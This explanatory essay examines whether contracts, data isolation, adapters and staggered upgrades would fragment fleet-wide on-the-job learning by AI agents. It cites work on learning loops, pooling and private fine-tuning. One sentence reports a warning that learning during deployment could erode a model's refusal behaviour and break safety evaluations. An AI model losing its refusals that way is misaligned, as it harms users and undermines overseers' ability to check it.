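# Enterprise data isolation and rollout controls as brakes on fleet-wide learning by AI agents

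## On-the-job learning in AI agents and the argument that institutions would slow it

Continual learning is the process by which an AI system keeps gaining knowledge and skill from its work after release. Human employees routinely learn this way, but AI agents, the programs that companies now use to write software, answer customers or prepare documents, do so only weakly. Many researchers consider this gap one of the biggest obstacles to general-purpose AI. A single AI model usually runs as a very large number of identical copies. If every copy could learn from its own job and share the results with the others, all of them might improve together, and fast. One counterargument is that the contracts, laws and upgrade habits of the organisations that buy AI would cause the improvement to arrive in different places at different times.

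### Training, deployment and fixed weights

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a network of simple units that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. Other software lets the model work through a task in many steps, opening files or web pages as it goes. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others.

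The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, divides a model's life into two phases. During training, the developer feeds data through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. During deployment, people send the model new inputs, and it responds using weights that stay fixed, so praising a chatbot for a good answer does not change them. Transformer's January 2026 explainer, *Teaching AI to learn*, points out that an assistant that seems to remember a user is retrieving notes from a separate database.

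Developers have several reasons to avoid updating a model's weights. The oldest is catastrophic forgetting. A network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so training on something new overwrites part of what it had learned. People disagree about how serious this problem still is. Stephanie Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, considers it less of a problem in large models, which have more capacity and less interference, and notes that developers can replay old data alongside the new. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

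Training also needs supervision. The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes it as manual work in which people abandon failed approaches and fix stalled runs, and he expects a model that trained itself unattended to end up worse than it began. He also argues that if retraining a model on one company's code reliably taught it that code, the AI coding companies would all be selling the service, and they aren't. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that aggressive learning in use could therefore erode that habit.

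According to Wilf-Townsend, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as of December 2025. In August 2026, *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) still described an industry that ships numbered versions whose weights stay more or less fixed after release. There are narrower exceptions in coding. The company Cursor retrains its code-completion model several times a day, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report doing something similar with a larger coding model (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

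### Where a lasting change can live

An agent with fixed weights can still learn, because its weights are only one part of it. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. This criterion is close to yes-or-no, but how *effective* a continual learner is varies by degree, depending on how constantly it updates, how much it learns from each experience, and how well it retains old abilities. They list five places where an update can be stored.

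First, a developer can retrain all of a model's weights, or leave the base model untouched and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one customer or task. An adapter takes up about as much storage as a short phone video, according to Transformer, but works poorly for large changes in skill.

The context window is the text a model can use at one time. Models learn from it quickly. If a user corrects an assistant's first three paragraphs, the fourth is often better. This improvement normally disappears when the session closes unless something carries it forward, such as a memory bank. A memory bank stores notes, past episodes or instructions outside the model, and the agent retrieves whatever looks relevant. Coding agents already read such files when they start work on a project.

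The remaining two places are the surrounding software, which controls when the agent plans, splits up a task or checks its work, and the tools the agent can call. Agents can change both. One experimental system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, edited its own program in response to test results and raised its success rate on a set of software problems from 17% to 53%. Annie Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, argues more generally that an agent can improve without a new model, for instance by learning which tool to choose or how to check that a task is finished.

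Current systems do all this unevenly. *Continual Learning Bench*, a 2026 test, gives agents series of tasks with a hidden common structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy in a game. An agent can discover the structure only if it retains its experience from one task to the next. The frontier systems in the test often overfitted, meaning they drew too much from what they had just seen.

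### The claim about the whole fleet

A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it. Its fleet is all the running copies of that model, across every customer. A tenant is one customer organisation. The term comes from cloud computing, where many firms share the same machines but are kept isolated from one another. Pooling means combining what copies have learned at several tenants, or the data they learned from, into something that all of them use.

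The best-known claim about what pooling could do comes from a June essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025). After spending perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools for his own production work, he found the models mediocre at simple language tasks and, worse, unable to improve at them. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving written notes to the next beginner. No one would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. The models' inability to improve made him doubt that AI would transform the economy within a few years.

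For the same reason, Patel expected a great deal once the problem was solved. Copies of one model would take different jobs throughout the economy and learn them as people do, but unlike people they could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". In effect, one AI would be learning every job in the world. Patel called the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion usually means a loop in which AI systems inside a laboratory design better AI systems. Patel's version would come from breadth of experience, and he thought it could produce something like superintelligence quite rapidly with no further progress in algorithms. Patel (2025) repeated the idea in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which describes billions of human-like minds that can copy and merge what they learn.

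Patel attached caveats that later retellings tend to omit. He expected a broken early version to come first, rather than a single dramatic unveiling, because laboratories rush to release their innovations. He gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a human by 2032. In a reply under his essay, an *AI 2027* co-author gave the same odds for the end of 2028. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, learning arrives gradually through extra training runs, first weekly and later daily, with a growing share of data from real work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the takeoff might not be so rapid if learning efficiently from few examples takes a lot of computing power.

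In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes how a week's work could get into a model's weights through a method called on-policy self-distillation. An agent first works through a long session and builds up useful context. The developer then uses two versions of the same model, a "teacher" that has the whole session in context and a "student" that doesn't. As the student attempts a real problem, the training procedure compares its probabilities with the teacher's at each word and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference. This transfers information from the session, in part, into the student's weights. The method needs no outside check on the final answer, so it can be used for work that has no answer key. In Patel's scenario for late 2027, a user approves a week of work, the base model learns from it, and everyone else's AI gets a little better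 too.

Patel acknowledges that adjusting weights takes far more data than learning from context, so the self-updating products that companies have shipped all learn one thing from all their users. Cursor's code-completion model, for example, learns which edits users accept from more than 400 million requests a day. Learning how one firm works from that firm's sessions alone is harder. Patel argues that keeping everything in context won't work either, because context takes up too much memory. He cites Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that stores about 320 kilobytes for each token (a word or piece of a word) in context but 0.075 bits for each token of its training data, a 35-million-fold difference.

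Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that any of this matters in the way Patel supposes. Replying in his newsletter, Interconnects, he called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that language models won't learn as humans do, but that systems built from them will learn through longer context, better retrieval and more computing power. In his view, the models mostly lack information. Hardly anyone has put the whole context of their job into a form a model can read, though his own collected newsletter, at an estimated 500,000 tokens, would already have fitted into an existing model. He expected better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation around 2027. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a later forum post, takes much the same position.

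If Lambert is right, the fleet-wide version of the claim is somewhat weaker. A memory bank of one firm's documents improves that firm's agents, but its contents don't reach other firms unless somebody moves them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that change could be more abrupt, because models already have enormous knowledge in their weights and hundreds of pages in context but no path between the two. A working method of connecting them might therefore have large effects soon after it appeared.

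### The institutional argument

Patel gives little weight to organisational delay. In June 2025 he wrote that big companies were holding back because the models couldn't do the work, not because of stodgy management. By December he was calling slow economic diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". The institutional argument is that even if agents can learn on the job and pooling what they learn works technically, a provider selling to real customers may not get a sudden improvement across its fleet. It combines several reasons for doubt that people usually give separately.

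1. A sudden fleet-wide jump needs either pooling across tenants or an upgrade that reaches everyone at once. (The upgrade might be a better learning algorithm, which is a different thing from what the copies have already learned.)
2. The customers with the most valuable work forbid pooling. Their contracts bar the provider from training on their data, and Dinneen and Vagle note that every major provider has made a promise of this kind to its business customers.
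3. Law restricts pooling as well, above all where the data concern identifiable people.
4. Customers and regulators control when new versions arrive. A provider can publish an upgrade on a given day without anyone having to put it to work that day.
5. Providers cannot or will not override these limits.

The conclusion is that improvement would be staggered and fragmented, two outcomes that can occur separately. Improvement is staggered when the same gain reaches different tenants at different times, and fragmented when copies at different tenants learn different things and never combine them.

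The second and third premises are meant to rule out pooling, and the fourth is meant to rule out a simultaneous upgrade. The argument needs both parts because a fleet that pools nothing could still improve suddenly if everyone switched versions in the same week. The fifth premise has to keep holding even after customers' data becomes more valuable. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, expects the opposite, with laboratories offering discounts and access to their best models to win permission to train. The conclusion concerns only the timing and spread of improvements, and it is compatible with every tenant's agents becoming far more capable over a few years.

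### What "simultaneous" and "jump" have to mean

In their ordinary senses, "simultaneous" and "jump" are too vague to settle anything. A year of small daily updates looks gradual from one day to the next but looks like a jump when comparing January with December. Chan proposes asking how many continually learning models there are, how often they update, and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. Learning would be extremely fast, but if the five hundred models shared nothing, each would improve separately and there would be no fleet-wide jump.

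A "jump" should be measured by the gain an agent gets from other tenants' experience. *Continual Learning Bench* uses a gain measure to separate what a system has learned from what it could already do, and the same idea applies to a fleet. An evaluator would give a tenant's agent tasks of a kind that the tenant's own copies have never done but other tenants' copies have practised, then score it with and without the shared learning, on the same base model. The difference between the two scores is the pooled gain. To count as a jump, it should at least match the improvement customers ordinarily get from one main release to the next, since otherwise a routine upgrade would qualify. A new learning algorithm needs a slightly different test, because its benefit shows only after the copies have had some work to learn from.

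Testing whether a fleet improves "simultaneously" requires choosing a time window and a share of the fleet's work. Let S(t) be the fraction of that work done by improved copies t days after the first copy improves. Improvement could count as simultaneous if S passes one half within thirty days. Both figures are arbitrary, and a stricter critic could ask for 90%, but without specific figures neither side could be shown to be wrong.

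Whether an improvement counts as simultaneous depends as much on the unit of work as on the threshold. Suppose individuals and small firms account for 70% of a provider's requests but 30% of its revenue, and large, restricted tenants account for the rest. A pooled update reaches the first group in a week and the second after a year. S(30) is then 0.7 if work is counted by requests, which makes the improvement simultaneous, but 0.3 if it is counted by revenue, in which case the institutional argument holds.

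## Sending out a learning algorithm versus pooling what is learned

A provider can improve all its customers' agents by sending them a better learning algorithm or by pooling what the agents have already learned. Training bans and data isolation between tenants obstruct pooling but barely affect the delivery of a new algorithm. The strength of the institutional argument therefore depends partly on how much of the possible improvement would come from each method.

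### Two upgrades, four combinations

Let D_i be the experience that agents build up at firm i, including the tasks they received, what they did and how it turned out. A learning algorithm A takes a base model M and D_i and produces a more skilled agent, A(M, D_i). A provider can replace A with a better algorithm, A′, and leave each firm with only its own experience. It can instead keep A and apply it to D, the combined experience of all contributing firms. It can also do both or neither.

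| | Each firm learns alone | Firms pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Old algorithm** | A(M, D_i): a coding agent that keeps notes on one company's codebase | A(M, D): Cursor's code-completion model, which learns from all its users' edits |
| **New algorithm** | A′(M, D_i): fast learners that never exchange anything | A′(M, D): Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" |

A provider has sent only a learning algorithm if the upgrade would have been the same whatever work its customers' agents had done. If different work would have changed the upgrade, something learned at one tenant has reached the others, even if the provider removed every name and number first.

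In practice a better learning algorithm often arrives inside a new base model, because how fast a model learns from its context depends on its weights. ByteDance's Seed team measured this kind of learning in *EdgeBench* (2026). They gave five frontier agents 134 long tasks, let them work for at least twelve hours on each, and tracked the best score so far. The average score followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β), where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. Across models released since September 2025, learning speed roughly doubled every three months. A customer gets that faster learning by switching models, without contributing any data. (The agents were learning within one long task, though, and the curve doesn't tell us how much they would retain for the next job.)

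### Cases between the two

To agent builders, a skill is a reusable procedure that an agent can load when needed. The survey *SoK* (2026) counts plain-language playbooks, Python scripts and marketplace plugins as skills. A provider's engineers could write a skill for closing a company's monthly accounts and send it to every customer. That would share content without pooling any customer's experience. In the survey's case study, curated skills worked better than skills that agents generated for themselves.

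Sharing what is learned among one customer's agents doesn't pool it across the fleet either. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that copies will share one memory bank or even the same weight updates. Its early example is several Claude Code agents working on one task and reading the same notes file, and those agents would normally all belong to the same customer.

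*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pools what agents learn without changing any weights. Each user's agent uploads the full record of its sessions. A central agent groups the records by skill, compares each skill's successes with its failures, and rewrites the skill. Overnight the system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It keeps the new version only if it does better, and every user has it by morning. The researchers simulated only eight users over six days, which is too small a test to show how the benefit would grow in a real fleet. But a nightly cycle would easily fit inside a thirty-day window for "simultaneous" improvement.

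*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the session records with the customer. Each customer's agent turns its experience into a patch, a set of additions, edits and deletions to its skill files, and is told to leave out details of the particular task. A server then combines the patches. This is still pooling, because the patches depend on the work each agent did. Across 20 families of tasks, agents that shared patches had success rates up to 44.4% higher than agents that improved their skills alone. Rewriting the shared lessons for each customer also worked better than maintaining one library for all of them, by 12.2% on average, so pooling can raise every customer's performance even as the copies of the agent become less alike.

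Aggregate statistics carry much less information. Suppose a provider counts failures by tool, finds that one spreadsheet function causes an eighth of them, and rewrites the instructions for that function. Every customer benefits from the others' failures, though no customer's text has been shared. The engineers know from the count where to look, but they still have to work out the right procedure themselves.

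The other extreme is a central model distilled from many copies, meaning it is trained to reproduce what they can do. Patel relays AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents could do specialised jobs, then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" that absorbs it in batches. Patel acknowledged in August 2026 that updating one customer's weights is easier than merging many such variants into the main model, but he expects researchers to solve merging too.

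### A thousand sealed firms

According to *FedSkillGit* (2026), most existing methods for improving skills assume that the experience has a single owner or is stored where a central system can read it. Suppose that neither is true, and a provider sends the same excellent learning algorithm to a thousand firms that are completely isolated from one another. No sessions, skill files or failure counts pass between them.

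The agents' rate of learning jumps at once, but most of the improvement in their skill comes later, because they have had no new work to learn from yet. Firms with good records are a partial exception. If a company has kept ten years of support tickets and their resolutions, its agents might study them over a weekend and start on Monday with a good deal of experience.

After that, each firm improves at its own pace. Suppose an agent needs a thousand tasks to become good at a job. A call centre that takes a thousand calls a day reaches that number in one day, while a law firm that handles five acquisitions a week needs almost four years. Feedback also arrives at different speeds. A programmer's agent sees a failed test within seconds, but a bank may not find out for years that its agent approved a bad loan.

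Even so, agents at different firms might learn many of the same things at about the same time. They start from the same model, with the same weaknesses, and many of them use the same software and fill in the same forms. Hundreds could discover the same spreadsheet trick in the same week without sharing anything. Ma and colleagues wanted to eliminate this duplication, since it leaves every user to rediscover the same solutions. Complete isolation would therefore limit how far each firm's agents get, but it wouldn't necessarily stop common skills from improving across many firms at once.

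If each firm's agents learned only from that firm's work, some knowledge would never form. Consider a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks. A firm with a thousand tasks has about a 1% chance of ever meeting it, whereas the combined record of a thousand such firms would contain about ten cases. Ma and colleagues point out that one user rarely produces enough evidence to separate a general improvement from a fix that happens to work locally. Trying the same skill with many users in different settings reveals the difference. Without such comparisons, a firm's agents could pick up a bad habit and never find out that it was one. No single system would learn every job in the economy, because each would specialize in its own firm's work.

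Chan's scenario, in which every Fortune 500 company has its own learning model, is the same experiment with larger firms. Even a model updated every minute couldn't learn from experience its company had never had. Chan also imagines half of all adults having a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives. An assistant sees far fewer tasks than a company's agents do, so isolation would hold back its general skills more, although much of what it needs to know concerns only one person. Separate models for individuals might also be expensive to run. Patel estimates that running a private set of weights for one person could use computing hardware a hundred times less efficiently, because the hardware works best when thousands of requests share the same weights.

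### What refusal costs a pool

A simple learning curve illustrates how much pooling might help. In this example, an agent's relative error is n^(−0.2), where n is the number of tasks experienced and the error on the first task is 1. Each tenfold increase in experience then cuts the error by 37%. The example also assumes that each firm supplies 1,000 tasks and that every task is equally useful for learning at all firms. All these numbers, including the exponent, are illustrative.

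| Firms contributing | Tasks in the pool | Relative error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.251 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.158 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.063 |

A firm that learns alone has four times the error of the full pool of a thousand firms. Partial refusal raises the error much less. If 80% of the firms refuse, the remaining 200 still achieve 87% of the full pool's improvement. When a fraction r refuses, the error grows by a factor of (1 − r)^(−0.2), which is 1.38 for r = 0.8. Even ten willing firms get about half the improvement.

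Firms that refuse to share their data may also benefit from the pooled model, since isolating a customer's data doesn't have to stop that customer from receiving improvements. Unless the provider withholds the model from them, all thousand firms can use it and reach an error of 0.087. So even if the institutional argument is correct that most large customers forbid training on their data, the whole fleet could still improve suddenly.

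A better algorithm can lower a firm's error as much as a larger pool can. If the new algorithm extracts ten times as much from each task, a sealed firm's error falls from 0.251 to 0.158, as if ten firms had pooled under the old one. If it instead doubles the exponent to 0.4, the sealed firm's error falls to 0.063, which matches the thousand-firm pool. A ban on training would not prevent that improvement, though slow upgrades might delay it. At the doubling rate in *EdgeBench*, a tenfold gain in learning speed would take about ten months if the trend continued and carried over from single tasks to whole jobs, which is far from certain.

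### When the refusing firms do different work

The calculation treats tasks as interchangeable, so a thousand tasks at a software company improve an agent's work at a hospital as much as a thousand tasks at a hospital would. Suppose the 800 refusing firms are hospitals, banks and chip designers, and none of the contributors does similar work. Agents at the refusing firms then learn nothing from the pool, and their error stays at 0.251. The refusal rate is still 80%, but the average error across all thousand firms is now 0.218, only slightly better than if nobody had pooled.

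So it matters a great deal who refuses. A field remains outside the pool only if almost everyone in it refuses, or if the few who agree do an unusual part of the work. If ten of a hundred hospitals contribute, for example, the other ninety can reach 0.158 on hospital work. Providers can also buy some of what they lack. Millidge, whom Patel quotes, describes laboratories spending billions of dollars on doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions and example answers.

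Web data offers a measured analogue, because site owners can tell crawlers not to collect their pages. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without the sites that had opted out. As of January 2025, leaving those sites out barely reduced general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research. The models were small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and web pages differ from work experience. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if a refusal to share data has little effect wherever someone else has published the same information.

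### Company-specific skills and diminishing returns

Pooling may also help less than expected because much of what an agent learns at one firm is useless at another. In December 2025 Patel argued that people underrate how many skills are specific to a company. He described a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained for it. But Patel thought it wasn't worth building one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. He argued that human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks without a custom pipeline for each.

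Suppose half of an agent's error comes from gaps in general skill, which a pool can fill, and half from gaps in local knowledge, which only the firm's own experience can fill. With all thousand firms pooling, the error is 0.157, compared with 0.063 if the pool could fill every gap. If 80% refuse, it is 0.169. The possible jump is much smaller, and refusal makes even less difference to it. If Patel is right about company-specific skills, the fleet-wide jump shrinks whether or not customers agree to pool. This supports the institutional argument's conclusion but makes its premises about contracts less important.

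However, picking up local knowledge quickly can itself be a general skill. For example, the conventions of a laboratory's slides are local, but an agent might well learn best how to work out unfamiliar conventions quickly from the slides of hundreds of laboratories.

Patel also expected diminishing returns to the number of deployed copies. The first thousand consulting agents would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed. He suspected that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies. On the assumed curve above, the first thousand firms reduce the error from 0.251 to 0.063, and a second thousand reduce it only to 0.055. Diminishing returns make an explosion from sheer breadth of experience less likely, but they also allow a provider to manage without most of its customers' data.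 How soon returns diminish probably depends on the job. Consulting work may become repetitive fairly quickly, while in scientific research even a very late copy could find something new and important.

In the same essay, Patel doubted that the first laboratory to make progress on continual learning would dominate the market, because rivals could try the new feature, work out how it was made and copy it. Copying seems more plausible for a learning algorithm than for learned content, since knowing how a competitor's agents learn doesn't reveal what they have learned at thousands of customers. By August 2026, Patel was predicting that the returns to being ahead would accelerate once deployment became part of training.

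Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will soon automate AI research. Automated research could produce better learning algorithms inside a laboratory without any experience from customers. But eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still held that the models' missing learning abilities make them less productive.

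### Measured gains from larger fleets

The clearest measurements of learning across a fleet come from robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), researchers had up to 96 two-armed robots practise the same task and update a shared control policy. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the system searched a common store of successful attempts, often by other robots, for moments similar to the few seconds before the failure, and gave the matches extra weight in training. The researchers then ran 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data.

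The only task that used all 96 robots was packing a phone and its accessories into a box and closing it. Before the shared learning began, the policy succeeded 79.2% of the time.

| Robots contributing | Success | Failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| 16 | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| 32 | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

The failure rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, far more steeply than n^(−0.2), so refusing to pool data substantially increases failures. The policy trained with 16 robots, a sixth of the fleet, failed eight times as often as the one trained with all 96. With only four or eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started, perhaps because the robots hadn't collected enough varied successes to learn from.

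There are several reasons to be cautious about the slope. The last row is based on only two failures in 120 trials. Other tasks levelled off sooner. Assembling a stool went from 92.5% with sixteen robots to 93.3% with thirty-two, and flower arranging reached 99.2% with eight and stayed there with sixteen. Each robot also collected data for a fixed time, so a small fleet might have done better if it had kept going. Finally, the robots in each fleet were the same model repeating the same task, so the results don't show how much a bank's agents would gain from what a hospital's agents learn.

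In the same experiment, doubling the number of robots helped less than using a better algorithm. With the algorithm's search for relevant successes turned off, sixteen robots reached only 64.2%, less than eight robots reached with it on.

In an earlier stage of training, in which human operators corrected the robots, using only one robot's data cut success at a phone-charging task from 15.8% to 0.8%. The researchers suggest that the policy may have fitted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. But they tested it on different robots, whereas a firm that isolates its data only needs its agents to work in its own environment. Such a firm might not notice this kind of narrowness until it changed its software or opened a new office.

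There is less evidence for software agents. *FLEX* (2025) reports that performance improves predictably as an agent's library of stored experience grows, and it also tests giving one model's library to another. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a diminishing-returns curve to results from runs with one to eight parallel agents, but those agents were cooperating on research tasks, not learning from deployment. Nobody seems to have published a comparable curve for agents working at many companies.

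*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that even in robotics, most known scaling laws describe training before deployment or extra computation during a single attempt, not a machine that keeps turning new experience into lasting skill. The work it reviews does suggest that robots often learn more from varied conditions than from repeating the same one. If that also holds for office work, a provider might learn more from one hospital willing to take part than from ten more software companies.

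## Learning inside one customer's boundary: adapters, private fine-tunes and federated learning

A hospital that won't contribute its records to a shared pool can still have agents that learn. It can store what they learn in an adapter or train a private copy of the whole model, and either way the learned content stays with the hospital. It can also join a federated scheme, in which its records stay on its own machines and only the resulting changes to the model go to a central server, which pools them with changes from other participants.

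### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. When a list of numbers x reaches a matrix W, the model multiplies the two and passes on the result, Wx. Ordinary retraining changes W itself. The most common kind of adapter, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B. The output becomes

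h = Wx + BAx

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 262,144 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. But A reduces 8,192 numbers to 16 before B expands them again, so the correction can only work along 16 independent directions. That may be why adapters work poorly for large changes in skill.

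Rank 16 is a realistic choice. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined 7,051 public adapters for seven popular base models and found a median rank of 16. The median adapter file for a model with 8 billion weights took up 160 megabytes.

### Many customers on one server

A provider can merge an adapter into the model by adding BA to W permanently. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but that copy serves only one customer. Alternatively, the provider can keep W shared and compute BAx separately for each request.

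*InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the shared arrangement works. If requests from a bank, a law firm and a retailer arrive together, the server multiplies all three by W in a single operation. It then computes a correction for each request from that customer's own A and B, and adds it only to that customer's result. All three customers use the same base model on the same chip, but nothing the law firm's agents have learned affects the bank's answers.

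Memory limits how many adapters can be ready at once. An adapter has to be in the chip's memory before its customer's request can run, or the request waits. At rank 64, an adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 takes 0.21 gigabytes, so 474 of them fit in 100 gigabytes. For a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, an adapter takes 6.18 gigabytes and only 16 fit. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, so part of its network consists of many parallel blocks, only a few of which it uses for each token. Its adapter has to include a separate A and B for every block. The researchers moved the adapters onto separate servers, which let the system handle about three times as many requests within the same time limit.

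Requests are spread very unevenly across customers' adapters. Kliukovkin cites a production system with more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, where the top five received over 70% of requests. Most of the others would have had little new experience to learn from. Researchers tend to test with far fewer adapters. Across the systems Kliukovkin reviewed, the median main experiment used 20, and none of the 62 systems addressed how to keep one tenant's heavy traffic from slowing another's.

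Separate adapters don't guarantee isolation. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), some servers save memory by reusing stored computations when different users send similar prompts, and attackers can exploit this sharing to recover parts of other users' prompts. Such a leak would expose a customer's text, but other customers' agents wouldn't learn a skill from it.

### When the base model changes

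An adapter is a correction to one particular W. If the provider replaces the base model, the correction may no longer fit.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, measured the accuracy lost when the base model under a personal adapter changes, using small models that run on phones. They trained adapters for 19 people on how each person tagged films, then switched to a newer base model. The old adapters couldn't load because the new model had different layers. Starting again from the vendor's general-purpose adapter lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points in one upgrade and 12.1 in another. A milder update changed only the weights, so the old adapters loaded, but accuracy still fell by 7.2 points and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

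Retraining on each person's history fixed the problem and made the new models more than two points better than the old ones, but it required keeping the films and the tags. As an alternative, the researchers ran the old personal model on the films again without the tags, recorded its outputs, and trained a new adapter to reproduce them. This method came within 1.7 points of full retraining and took 38 minutes on one phone.

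A company would face the same choice on a larger scale. *ReLoRA* (2026) points out that retraining every adapter after each change of base model delays the new version's arrival. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes converting adapters mathematically, with no data or retraining. Until such conversion works reliably, a firm with a well-trained adapter has a good reason to put off upgrading. Private learning therefore divides the fleet into separately trained agents and also helps to spread their upgrades over time.

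A firm can't put off changing base models forever if someone else hosts them. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base models, and will shut down those of GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Microsoft, which hosts some of the same models, lets customers keep running a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for a year after Microsoft stops offering training on that model.

### Companies that train their own models

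OpenAI is also closing the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats well enough to make much fine-tuning unnecessary.

Other providers, by contrast, help customers build their own models. S&P Global (2026) singled out Amazon's Nova Forge, which lets companies build private variants of a model, from many launches that season. Mistral sells a similar service to companies and governments, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. A firm can also download an open-weight model and train it without involving the original developer.

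Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information, did this in 2026. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes how they retrained all of Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights. The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing. The whole programme, including staff and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million.

| Test (score, %) | Qwen3.5 before | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
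|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

The company closed most of the performance gap between an open model and one of Anthropic's best without giving any provider its data, though with some loss in coding and factual accuracy. An earlier attempt with simple adapters had gone worse, improving the targeted tasks but damaging other abilities, according to Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. Thomson handles only 5 to 10% of the computation in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still do much of the rest.

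Lorica gives another example, the software company C3 AI, whose in-house programming system doesn't appear in public training data. When models could only look up the documentation, they passed 11% of C3's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised the pass rate to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. C3 therefore trains its own model, and has done so five times as better open models came out.

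Thomson Reuters trained mostly on a large archive of legal, regulatory and news text, in a time-limited project, though it calls its method continual learning. Applied Compute, which trains private models for other firms, comes closer to learning on the job. In *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises*, its head of platform research, Denton (2026), says many clients hand over one batch of records from their agents' work and ask for a better agent. A few have started to let the model update while it serves live requests.

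Denton reports real but narrow gains. In one test, a coding agent kept working on problems without submitting its answer. After training on its recorded sessions, with hints to wrap up, it submitted 60% of the time instead of 22%, and its code passed as many tests as before. For one customer, a coding agent had to format links in an unusual way. Comments on its recent attempts raised its success rate from about 15% to about 80%. Someone could describe either habit in a sentence, and such habits are much easier to learn than an experienced employee's judgment.

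In *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning in use. It expects saved notes and revised instructions to spread first, because a person can inspect and reverse them, while concerns about privacy, auditing and rollback hold back changes to weights. Privately owned models were also uncommon in mid-2026. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found that businesses were experimenting with open-weight models but few used them widely, except in niches such as highly regulated industries. The institutional argument depends most on private learning being available in those industries.

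### Who can afford separate weights

Customers who use adapters share the cost of running the base model, but a fully retrained model has to run separately. Patel argues that, as a result, only big organisations can afford private weights.

The hundredfold penalty Patel estimates for one person's private weights comes from how chips read memory. A chip has to fetch the weights to produce each token, and one fetch can serve every sequence in progress. He estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous sequences to run efficiently.

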